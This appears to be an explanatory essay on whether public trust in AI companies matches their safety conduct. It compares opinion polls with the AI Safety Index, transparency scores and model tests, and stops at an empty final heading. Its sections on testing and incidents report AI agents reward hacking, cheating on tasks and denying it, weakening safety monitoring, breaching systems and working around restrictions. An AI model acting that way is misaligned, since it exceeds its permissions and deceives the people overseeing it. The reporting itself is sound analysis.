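# Does public trust in AI companies track their actual safety conduct?

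## What trust means, and what it would take for it to track conduct

Polling firms in dozens of countries regularly ask people how much they trust the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and a few expert panels grade how those companies handle the risks of their products. Comparing the two shows whether the companies the public trusts are the ones that take safety seriously. This matters to anyone who hopes public opinion will push the industry to be more careful.

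It isn't obvious whether public trust in OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, tracks its safety conduct. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), a study by the polling firm Morning Consult, found that the share of Nigerians who trusted ChatGPT was 80 percentage points higher than the share who distrusted it, while in Canada the difference was 3 points. OpenAI has the same leadership and sells largely the same product in both countries, so such different results would be hard to explain if Nigerians and Canadians were both judging how carefully it tests and releases its models.

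Safety conduct means what a company does about the risks of its AI: how it tests, what safeguards it uses, what it discloses, whether it keeps its commitments and how it handles incidents. Trust tracks that conduct if it is higher for companies with better conduct and changes when their conduct changes. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, matter most.

The margin in the Nigerian and Canadian figures is net trust, the percentage who trust a company minus the percentage who distrust it. According to Laughlin, in March and April 2026, 13% of American adults trusted OpenAI "a lot" and 19% "some", while 11% answered "not much" and 12% "not at all". OpenAI's net trust was therefore 32 minus 23, or 9. Another 44% had no opinion. Excluding them, 58% trusted the company and 42% did not, a net trust of about 16. This adjustment matters most for little-known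 companies. About 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, so its unadjusted net trust could not have exceeded 27 even if everyone with an opinion had trusted it. People may also trust a product more or less than its maker. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was 18, twice OpenAI's, so figures for the chatbot are only a rough substitute for figures on the company.

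### Trust and trustworthiness

Surveys measure trust as a person's stated willingness to rely on a company. Trustworthiness is whether the company deserves that reliance, regardless of what people believe. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill calls increasing trust in society a stupid aim. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. A better aim is to trust only the trustworthy, so people need to work out how trustworthy somebody is in a particular respect. O'Neill would look for competence, honesty and reliability in that respect. She might trust a schoolteacher she knows to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

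O'Neill has a low opinion of polls about trust. A sensible person asked "Do you trust greengrocers?" would reply "To do what?", but the poll doesn't allow that answer. Her lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, adds that attitudes, unlike considered judgements, can be detached from evidence. The number of people who trust an institution therefore doesn't show how trustworthy it is. Direct evidence is also hard to get, because those who are untrustworthy have to hide it.

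Part of the objection is weaker for AI companies than for O'Neill's own examples. A poll on "journalists" makes people average over thousands of individuals, only some of whom they would trust, whereas a poll on OpenAI names a single organisation. The other part of the objection, "to do what?", still applies, since a person may trust OpenAI's chatbot to draft a letter without trusting the company to decide whether a dangerous model is fit for release.

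O'Neill also doubts that what people tell pollsters matches how they behave. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she observes that people who claim to distrust all sorts of suppliers go on drinking tap water, although they could boil it or buy bottled water. The same doubt applies to chatbots. Laughlin found that self-reported use among Americans rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Yet in May 2026, 36% said they did not trust AI at all, nine points more than the previous August. Users who say this may still mean it, because giving up chatbots would not spare them the effects of a badly tested model that other people use. O'Neill concedes that where opting out is impossible, behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. What people say is then almost the only evidence available, though it is weak.

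People can have good reasons to trust a company that is not trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust, which requires the other party to be trustworthy, from justified trust, which sometimes does not. Someone who has seen only good reports of a company, for example, may reason well from bad evidence. Clark (2024), in a thesis on trust in business, describes trust as a set of attitudes that attempt to track the features that make someone trustworthy. That attempt can fail as easily from missing information as from carelessness.

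### Order and level

Trust can track conduct in order, meaning the public trusts safer companies more, or in level, meaning it trusts each company as much as its conduct deserves. The public could rank every company correctly and still trust the whole industry far too much. Whether the level is right is a much harder question than whether the order is.

Two rankings are enough to check whether the order of companies by trust matches their order by conduct, but judging the level of trust also requires a rule for how much trust a given standard of conduct has earned, and there is no agreed rule. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts, working for a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, graded nine companies from A to F. The highest overall grade was a C+, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*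 (2026). There is no formula for converting a C+ into a net trust score. One reader might conclude that almost any trust is too much when the best company gets a C+, while another might think the grade is good enough for low-stakes uses such as suggesting recipes, or that the graders worry more about catastrophe than most people do. The reviewers applied absolute standards, but each chose how to weight them, so the grades already reflect views about which risks matter most. To settle the right level of trust, people would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it on behalf of others.

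Narrower claims about the level of trust are possible where a company has made a definite promise. Four of the graded companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had promised to stop development unilaterally if their models came near certain danger thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute reports that all four have since weakened or dropped that promise. Anyone who was counting on it trusted too much on that point, which is clear without converting grades to percentages. O'Neill thinks people usually need to judge whether a specific claim or commitment is reliable, and only rarely whether an institution is trustworthy overall.

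### Three comparisons

The most direct check compares companies within one country. Americans answer the same question about several AI brands in the same months, which holds the survey method and the national mood roughly constant. If the companies with better safety grades are also more trusted, that counts as tracking, but the match could arise even if the public knew nothing about safety. A well-run company might earn trust by making a better product. Trust may also carry over from a parent brand. Laughlin credits part of the rise of Google's chatbot Gemini in Japan to Google Search, the most trusted brand of any kind there. With so few companies, the match could also be chance. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a random ranking would match the experts' one time in 24 and come close more often. A mismatch, in turn, could arise because most people have never formed a view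 of the safest company.

Trust in a single company can also be compared across countries. A company's central decisions, such as which dangers it tests for and when it releases a model, are the same for everyone, so trust that followed those decisions would be about equally high everywhere. Large differences between countries suggest that trust also depends on something else. Conduct could still explain them if the company behaves worse in some places, for instance by testing its safeguards less thoroughly in some languages. Lower trust in those places would count as tracking, but the AI Safety Index could not confirm it because it gives each company one overall grade. Other likely causes include institutional trust, meaning a person's general confidence in government, business, media and similar bodies, and the mix of people who answer the survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026),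 an annual review of data on AI, warns that online polls in emerging economies can over-represent younger, more urban and more educated people. That warning concerns a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, largely about AI at work. The mix of respondents is probably not the whole explanation, because the differences between countries in that survey held after controls for age and education. Equal trust everywhere would be weak evidence of tracking, since people who knew nothing about the company's conduct might also trust it equally.

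Another test is to compare trust before and after an event. If trust tracks conduct, it should fall when a serious failure comes to light, and fall further for the company responsible than for its competitors. It should rise when a company visibly improves. But other news also affects trust. Average net trust in ten AI brands in the United States fell from a peak near 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 the following April. Laughlin links the decline to headlines about mental-health and privacy incidents with chatbots, which are relevant to safety conduct, and to layoffs that employers attributed to AI, which mostly aren't. Tracking a competitor over the same months helps separate the effect of the event from general changes in trust, unless the event also damages trust in the competitor. Such spillover, where one company's behaviour changes trust in another, would make the responsible company's loss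 look smaller than it was.

Disclosing failures is part of good safety conduct, but a company that does so may lose trust that a secretive one keeps. Its trust score would then respond to safety news while moving in the wrong direction.

### What the survey questions measure

Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing". Respondents have to decide for themselves what that means, and it could cover prices, politics or customer service. But because the question names the brand, it is the only one of the four wordings compared here that can be used to rank companies against each other.

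The polling firm Ipsos asks more specifically whether people trust that "companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". The question is from its AI Monitor, which covered 30 countries in 2025 and which Stanford HAI reproduces. Protecting data is part of responsible conduct, but a company could do it perfectly and never check whether its model helps people build weapons. Companies that use AI also include banks, shops and airlines, so the answers may have little to do with the few firms that build frontier models.

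Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) comes closer. Pew asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies to "develop and use" AI responsibly. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. Respondents could well have taken "responsibly" to include safety testing, along with copyright, energy use and the treatment of workers. The question groups companies that develop AI with those that use it and names none of them, so one company's improvement would affect the results only if it changed opinion of the whole group.

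In the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans commissioned by Anthropic (2026), 15% expressed trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The question was about decision-making authority. People can think a drug company's laboratory is excellent and still want a regulator to approve its medicines, and they can view AI companies the same way. The low figure is therefore not necessarily a judgment of the companies' conduct, and better conduct might not raise it.

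None of the four wordings mentions safety testing or safeguards. The closest items come from a separate May 2026 survey of 1,048 American adults, reported by Laughlin. Only 13% agreed that US AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 13% that they respond quickly when those products cause harm, while 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Those answers concern conduct, but they cover the industry as a whole rather than individual companies. Other polls measure support for safety testing as a policy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% in favour of making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and Gallup found majorities for independent expert testing. Neither result shows which companies people think test well.

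### How people could learn about safety conduct

Most people's direct evidence about an AI company is its product. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 44% of American adults ever use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude. Regular users learn whether a chatbot is helpful and perhaps what it refuses to do. They can't see which dangerous capabilities the company tested for, or whether managers overruled the safety staff before a release.

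News reaches people who never use the product, but it covers failures more than successes. O'Neill remarks that untrustworthiness gets the attention while trustworthy performance is "nothing to write home about". If a company cancelled a dangerous release, outsiders might never hear of it, and it would get little coverage if they did.

Politics can change people's opinions of AI companies without any news about the companies' conduct. Gottfried and colleagues report that in 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to handle AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats, while the national total was still 59%. Republicans and Democrats may have weighed the same companies' conduct differently, but signals from party leaders seem at least as likely to explain the divergence.

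The remaining option is to rely on expert verdicts. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to make safety practices visible, so that companies' reputations depend on them, and outlets such as Axios report the grades to people who would never read the underlying evidence. Companies' own assurances are a poor substitute. The index's reviewers found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what those companies did. An outside grade is the kind of indirect evidence that O'Neill thinks complex societies have to rely on, but she is wary of simple ratings. School league tables are easy to read because they treat a good mark in one subject as equal to a good mark in any other. A single letter for a company's safety rests on similar assumptions about how to combine different kinds of things, so a reader who sees only the letter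 has to trust the graders.

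## How AI companies' safety conduct is measured, and what the measures show

Outsiders judge an AI company's safety conduct mostly by reading what it publishes. They can also test its models or count the failures that become public. The AI Safety Index covers the widest range of conduct, so the other measures are most useful as checks on it.

### How the AI Safety Index works

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Its staff drew on company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey, and sorted what they found under 37 indicators. An indicator is a narrow topic, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators belong to six domains:

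- Risk assessment: how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- Current harms: how its models score on safety benchmarks, how it protects users' privacy, how it responds to serious incidents and what it does for armed forces.
- Safety frameworks: how good its published policy on dangerous capabilities is.
- Existential safety: how well prepared it is to control future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
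- Governance and accountability: whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and how it treats whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: what it discloses, which voluntary codes it has joined and how it lobbies.

The seven reviewers graded only the domains they knew best. The institute converts their letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score. Because every domain counts equally, the four indicators on existential safety have as much weight in total as the ten on information sharing. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed on Anthropic's C+ or were widely split.

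The table gives the July 2026 results, along with each company's overall grade from December 2025.

| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
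| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades are rounded down, which exaggerates some differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02, and Anthropic fell just short of a B-.

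Existential safety is the weakest or joint-weakest domain for all nine companies. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three got Ds rather than Fs because they have published more relevant research and supported outside researchers more. The top three do best on information sharing, where companies earn marks mostly for publishing things.

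Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, scored higher than Meta in the current harms domain. Alibaba's models did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers expected, while one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. xAI failed that domain after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. In the risk assessment domain, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These controlled experiments measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause serious harm, and would give the most direct evidence on whether a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time.

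### What changed since December 2025

Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also did worse. Changes to the index may explain some of this. The institute added two indicators on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. A company with a bad incident record could therefore have lost marks in July for things it was already doing in December.

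Between July 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's scores rose from 2.64 to 2.66 for Anthropic, from 2.10 to 2.28 for OpenAI and from 1.76 to 2.01 for Google DeepMind, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. OpenAI's score was higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, despite its lower letter grade. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the December edition, Cumming (2025) described a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest. The gap between third and fourth place was 0.53 points in July 2025 and 0.69 a year later, so the divide has persisted even though a different company is now fourth.

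### The weakened pledges to pause

The leading companies' scores held steady while they all retreated from a central promise. Anthropic's retreat is the clearest case because the old and new texts are both public. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework of its kind. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would stop developing and deploying them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old text, which committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to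 follow the safety procedures.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In the new text, quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". A pause now depends on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders and on what competitors are doing. Under version 3.2, the slightly later version covered by the Future of Life Institute's evidence, Anthropic may consider how its "model capabilities and risk mitigations compare to those of relevant competitors" when it justifies going ahead with a model. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve.

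Anthropic's stated reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some merit. If only the most careful developer stops, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the careful one will have less influence over what happens next.

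Critics disagree about how bad the change was. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but credits it for doing so openly rather than quietly breaking them later. Others dispute whether the old promise was ever unconditional. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter replied that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others adopted equivalent policies, it could have written that. The index's reviewers were harsher, and one said the retreat had undermined all companies' safety frameworks because each company now has a reason to wait for the others.

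The change made Anthropic's conduct harder to check, even if the company is right that pausing alone would do no good. Under the old policy, an outsider could in principle compare a model's capabilities with the company's safeguards and judge whether Anthropic should have stopped, though this was never easy because Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Now the outsider also has to assess the company's opinion of its competitors.

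The other three companies changed their policies in a similar direction. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' models already create. The company must publicly disclose any such change, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than those developers. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but only if several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

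Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after the change, and its framework still earned the highest grade in its domain. That may be fair, because the framework remains the most detailed of the nine and became stricter in some respects, such as outside review of its risk reports. But an average over 37 indicators can hide the loss of a promise that many people would consider the most important.

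### How far the grades can be trusted

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, is also an advocate on AI policy. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It also lists among its own projects the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. It is odd for an index of safety practices to give marks for supporting the publisher's own projects, but the effect is small. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, those two would together account for about 3% of the overall grade.

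The choice of reviewers probably matters more. Axios points out that several of them, including computer scientist Stuart Russell, have significant concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an advocacy group. A panel of optimists would presumably have given higher grades, and might not have failed every company outside the top three on existential safety. But a strict panel mainly lowers every company's grade, so the ranking can still be right even if the panel is too gloomy. The ranking would be partly wrong if the panel also gave credit for sounding worried, which may have hurt Mistral, whose leaders play down extreme risks and which came last.

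Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. On current harms, one might have given the most weight to benchmark scores and another to lawsuits over users' suicides. Without the individual grades, nobody can measure how much this changed the results. Reweighting whole domains could not change which three companies lead, because Google DeepMind, third overall, has a higher grade than each of the six companies below it in all six domains. Anthropic has the top score in five domains, so displacing it would take a very heavy weight on the sixth, risk assessment, where OpenAI leads. Small differences could change the order further down. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart, a gap that answering the survey could by itself account for.

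The index's most serious weakness is its reliance on what companies choose to reveal. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The index leaves out some important conduct, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. A company with excellent safeguards would score badly if it published little about them, while one whose engineers ignore its excellent safety documents could score well unless someone leaked that fact. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a summary in the trade publication eWeek, warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

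The five companies that answered the index's safety survey ranked above all four that didn't. xAI had answered in every previous edition, and dropped three places the first time it didn't. This pattern probably arises both because careful companies are more willing to answer and because answering gives reviewers more reasons to award marks, but the index can't separate the two effects.

Chinese companies may score lower because they have less need to publish the kind of voluntary promises that earn marks in the index. Chinese law already requires them to register their algorithms and pass security assessments before release. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to correct for this, but left them to decide how much weight to give the rules. Mistral, a French company, complained to Axios that the approach penalises open models, which customers can download, modify and fit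 with their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by further training. Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the model. Openness is a weaker excuse for having no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, since neither depends on how a company distributes its models.

### Measures of transparency and kept promises

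The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on how much they disclose about building and releasing their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet. IBM scored highest, with 95. xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14, and Stanford HAI reports that they share nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks.

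Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all finished in the middle on transparency, well behind IBM, whereas three of them lead the AI Safety Index. These results are compatible because the transparency researchers also give marks for disclosures about training data, computing power and environmental impact, which a company can withhold while testing its models carefully. IBM doesn't appear in the AI Safety Index, so the two panels don't disagree about it. Google, OpenAI and Meta prepared their own transparency reports, while the researchers compiled one for Anthropic, although Anthropic had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey.

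Another approach is to check whether companies have kept specific promises. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models and protection of model weights, the files somebody would need to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. These zeros are hard to interpret, because a company with strong security has good reasons not to describe it in public. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Transparency Index, and both projects rely on public documents, so their findings aren't fully independent.

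At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to develop safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's evidence allows a rough check on these promises. Mistral signed, but by June 2026 it had published no framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks, but most of their thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers, so it is difficult to tell when a model has crossed one. xAI has numerical thresholds for some risks, but it names nobody responsible for acting on them and says that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The weakened pause pledges are also hard to reconcile with the promise not to proceed, which made no exception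 for competitors' actions.

### Testing the models directly

Tests of a company's models depend much less on what the company says about itself. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent fools the scoring system, or does something it shouldn't, instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five attempts at every variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

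In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the results, reports that Anthropic's two latest models cheated in 4.1%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Open models from Z.ai and two other developers also ranked near the bottom.

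A model's cheating rate is also evidence about the company, which chooses how to train the model and whether it is ready to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, thinks that cheating depends largely on training methods and not just on how capable a model is. Learning to cheat may also lead to worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

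There are still reasons to interpret these numbers carefully. Gray Swan's score is the mean of 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a model always cheated would add 4 percentage points, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's best models. A company's results also depend on which of its models is tested. Scores for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and a user of its free or cheap products may well get one of the worse ones. Reward hacking is also only one kind of risk, and a company could train its agents not to cheat and still treat whistleblowers badly.

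The UK institute's own tests in July 2026 ranked the top two companies in the opposite order. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives the rates at which five models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's three models did so in 11.4% to 14.1% of attempts, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 attempts per model, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be chance, but some of the smaller differences could be. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models also did not admit to cheating when asked. OpenAI's models may have improved between July and December, or they may cheat more on hacking tasks than on office work. Because the two sets of tests used different models, comparing them can't show which explanation is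 right.

### Where the rankings agree

The measures are most consistent for xAI, which failed the AI Safety Index, tied for last place on transparency and had the second-highest cheating rate that Gray Swan reported. Because the cheating tests don't depend on documents or on the Future of Life Institute's panel, xAI's low grade is unlikely to result only from the index's biases. The evidence against Mistral and DeepSeek is weaker because it comes mostly from their lack of documents.

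Anthropic and OpenAI also score above the other companies on most measures, but which of the two scores higher depends on the measure. Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index and did better than OpenAI in the UK tests, while OpenAI leads on the White House commitments and in Gray Swan's tests. Google DeepMind is third in the index, but its models' cheating rates vary too much to confirm that ranking.

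Grouping the companies therefore makes more sense than using their exact ranks for a comparison with public trust. If people trusted OpenAI slightly more than Anthropic, that wouldn't show that they had misjudged the two companies' safety conduct, but trusting xAI more than either would be much harder to defend.

### Why incident counts mislead

Public counts of the incidents caused by each company's AI can be misleading, because they depend on how many incidents happened, what share of them the company noticed, and what share of those it published. Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents, notices 9 and publishes all 9. A careless one has 100, notices 20 and publishes 1. The careful company's public count is nine times higher, although it had a tenth as many incidents.

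By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI's agents may have behaved unusually badly, or the company may have searched its records unusually hard. The count also depends on how many agents a company runs. At the same standard of care, a company with ten times as many agents should expect about ten times as many incidents. A competitor that has published no cases may have had none, missed them or not disclosed them.

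Some misbehaviour only comes to light if the company looks for it. On 20 October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and a company that believed the denial would have reported one fewer incident.

Even counting disclosures is arbitrary, because companies group incidents differently. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic put these actions into one report, while OpenAI published its cases separately. A count of announcements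 could therefore be 1 for Anthropic and 19 for OpenAI, and the difference would show almost nothing about their safety conduct.

The details of each incident, particularly how much harm it did and how quickly the company told those affected, are more useful than the number of incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police had marked it as spam, but Fortune reported that they objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The Medicare breach seems more serious, but both companies were slow. Anthropic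 did respond to its findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and a company would be unlikely to take such a disruptive step just for appearances.

Companies don't filter the reports that users post publicly, but those reports are skewed by who posts them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and labels them as reports rather than verified events. An automated classifier rated 41% of them as negligible and 3% as severe. Programmers write most of the posts on those sites, so a company whose agents are popular with programmers will attract more complaints than one whose agents they rarely use.

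The AI Safety Index handles incidents better than a simple count would, because its reviewers consider how a company responded. For instance, reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for properly dealing with an agent that had acted without permission. But disclosing a serious incident helps a company on the indicator for reporting such incidents and may still hurt it on the indicator for its incident record. The reviewers also disagreed about how to judge companies with no reported whistleblowing cases. Some saw little to evaluate, while others counted the lack of known retaliation in the companies' favour.

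The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the July grades don't reflect the October disclosures or the break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Until the institute publishes its next edition, comparing its grades with opinion polls from autumn 2026 means comparing expert judgments made before those events with public opinion after them.

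## How trust in AI companies differs between countries

Comparing trust in one company across many countries keeps its central safety decisions fixed while nearly everything else varies. Morning Consult, which has the widest data for this comparison, surveys people online every day about their trust in thousands of brands in more than 40 countries. Laughlin reports that between 700 and 5,000 people a month answer for each brand in each country. Sampling error could move net trust by about 7 points in either direction with 700 answers, and by about 3 with 5,000. Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT in more countries than any other AI brand.

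### ChatGPT in 28 countries

The table shows ChatGPT's net trust in spring 2026. For 15 of the countries, it also gives the change in net trust between April 2025 and April 2026 for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

| Country | Region | ChatGPT net trust | ChatGPT, change over the year | Gemini, change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Africa | 80.4 | – | – |
| India | Asia | 72.5 | +9.9 | +22.3 |
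| Vietnam | Asia | 59.6 | +5.7 | +31.2 |
| Brazil | South America | 55.5 | +8.2 | +29.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | Asia | 55.2 | – | – |
| Indonesia | Asia | 54.8 | +11.0 | +19.6 |
| Egypt | Africa | 54.7 | – | – |
| Colombia | South America | 54.6 | – | – |
| South Africa | Africa | 50.2 | – | – |
| Mexico | North America | 47.8 | – | – |
| South Korea | Asia | 47.1 | +4.9 | +26.2 |
| Thailand | Asia | 45.7 | – | – |
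| Philippines | Asia | 44.3 | – | – |
| Argentina | South America | 43.2 | – | – |
| Turkey | Europe | 38.9 | – | – |
| Spain | Europe | 35.8 | +4.0 | +15.8 |
| Germany | Europe | 21.8 | +4.5 | +9.6 |
| Poland | Europe | 21.3 | +2.4 | +5.8 |
| Italy | Europe | 21.2 | +3.7 | +10.4 |
| Japan | Asia | 21.0 | – | – |
| France | Europe | 19.9 | +4.7 | +9.6 |
| US | North America | 18.0 | -1.4 | +6.0 |
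| Russia | Europe | 12.7 | – | – |
| UK | Europe | 11.2 | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | Europe | 10.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| Netherlands | Europe | 10.0 | – | – |
| Australia | Oceania | 6.7 | -6.5 | +3.2 |
| Canada | North America | 3.0 | -3.1 | +0.5 |

In all 28 countries, more people trust ChatGPT than distrust it, and the average score is 36. The table only partly supports Laughlin's claim that distrust of AI is almost entirely concentrated in the English-speaking developed world. The Netherlands, Sweden and Russia score about the same as the UK, and the US score is much closer to France's than to Canada's.

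English-speaking countries stand out more in how trust changed over the year. ChatGPT lost net trust only in the US, Canada and Australia, and it gained most in Indonesia, India and Brazil, where it was already popular. The gap between India and Canada widened by 13 points. Some of the smaller changes could be sampling error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why all the losses were in rich English-speaking countries and the four largest gains were in emerging economies.

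### Why conduct can't explain most of the gap

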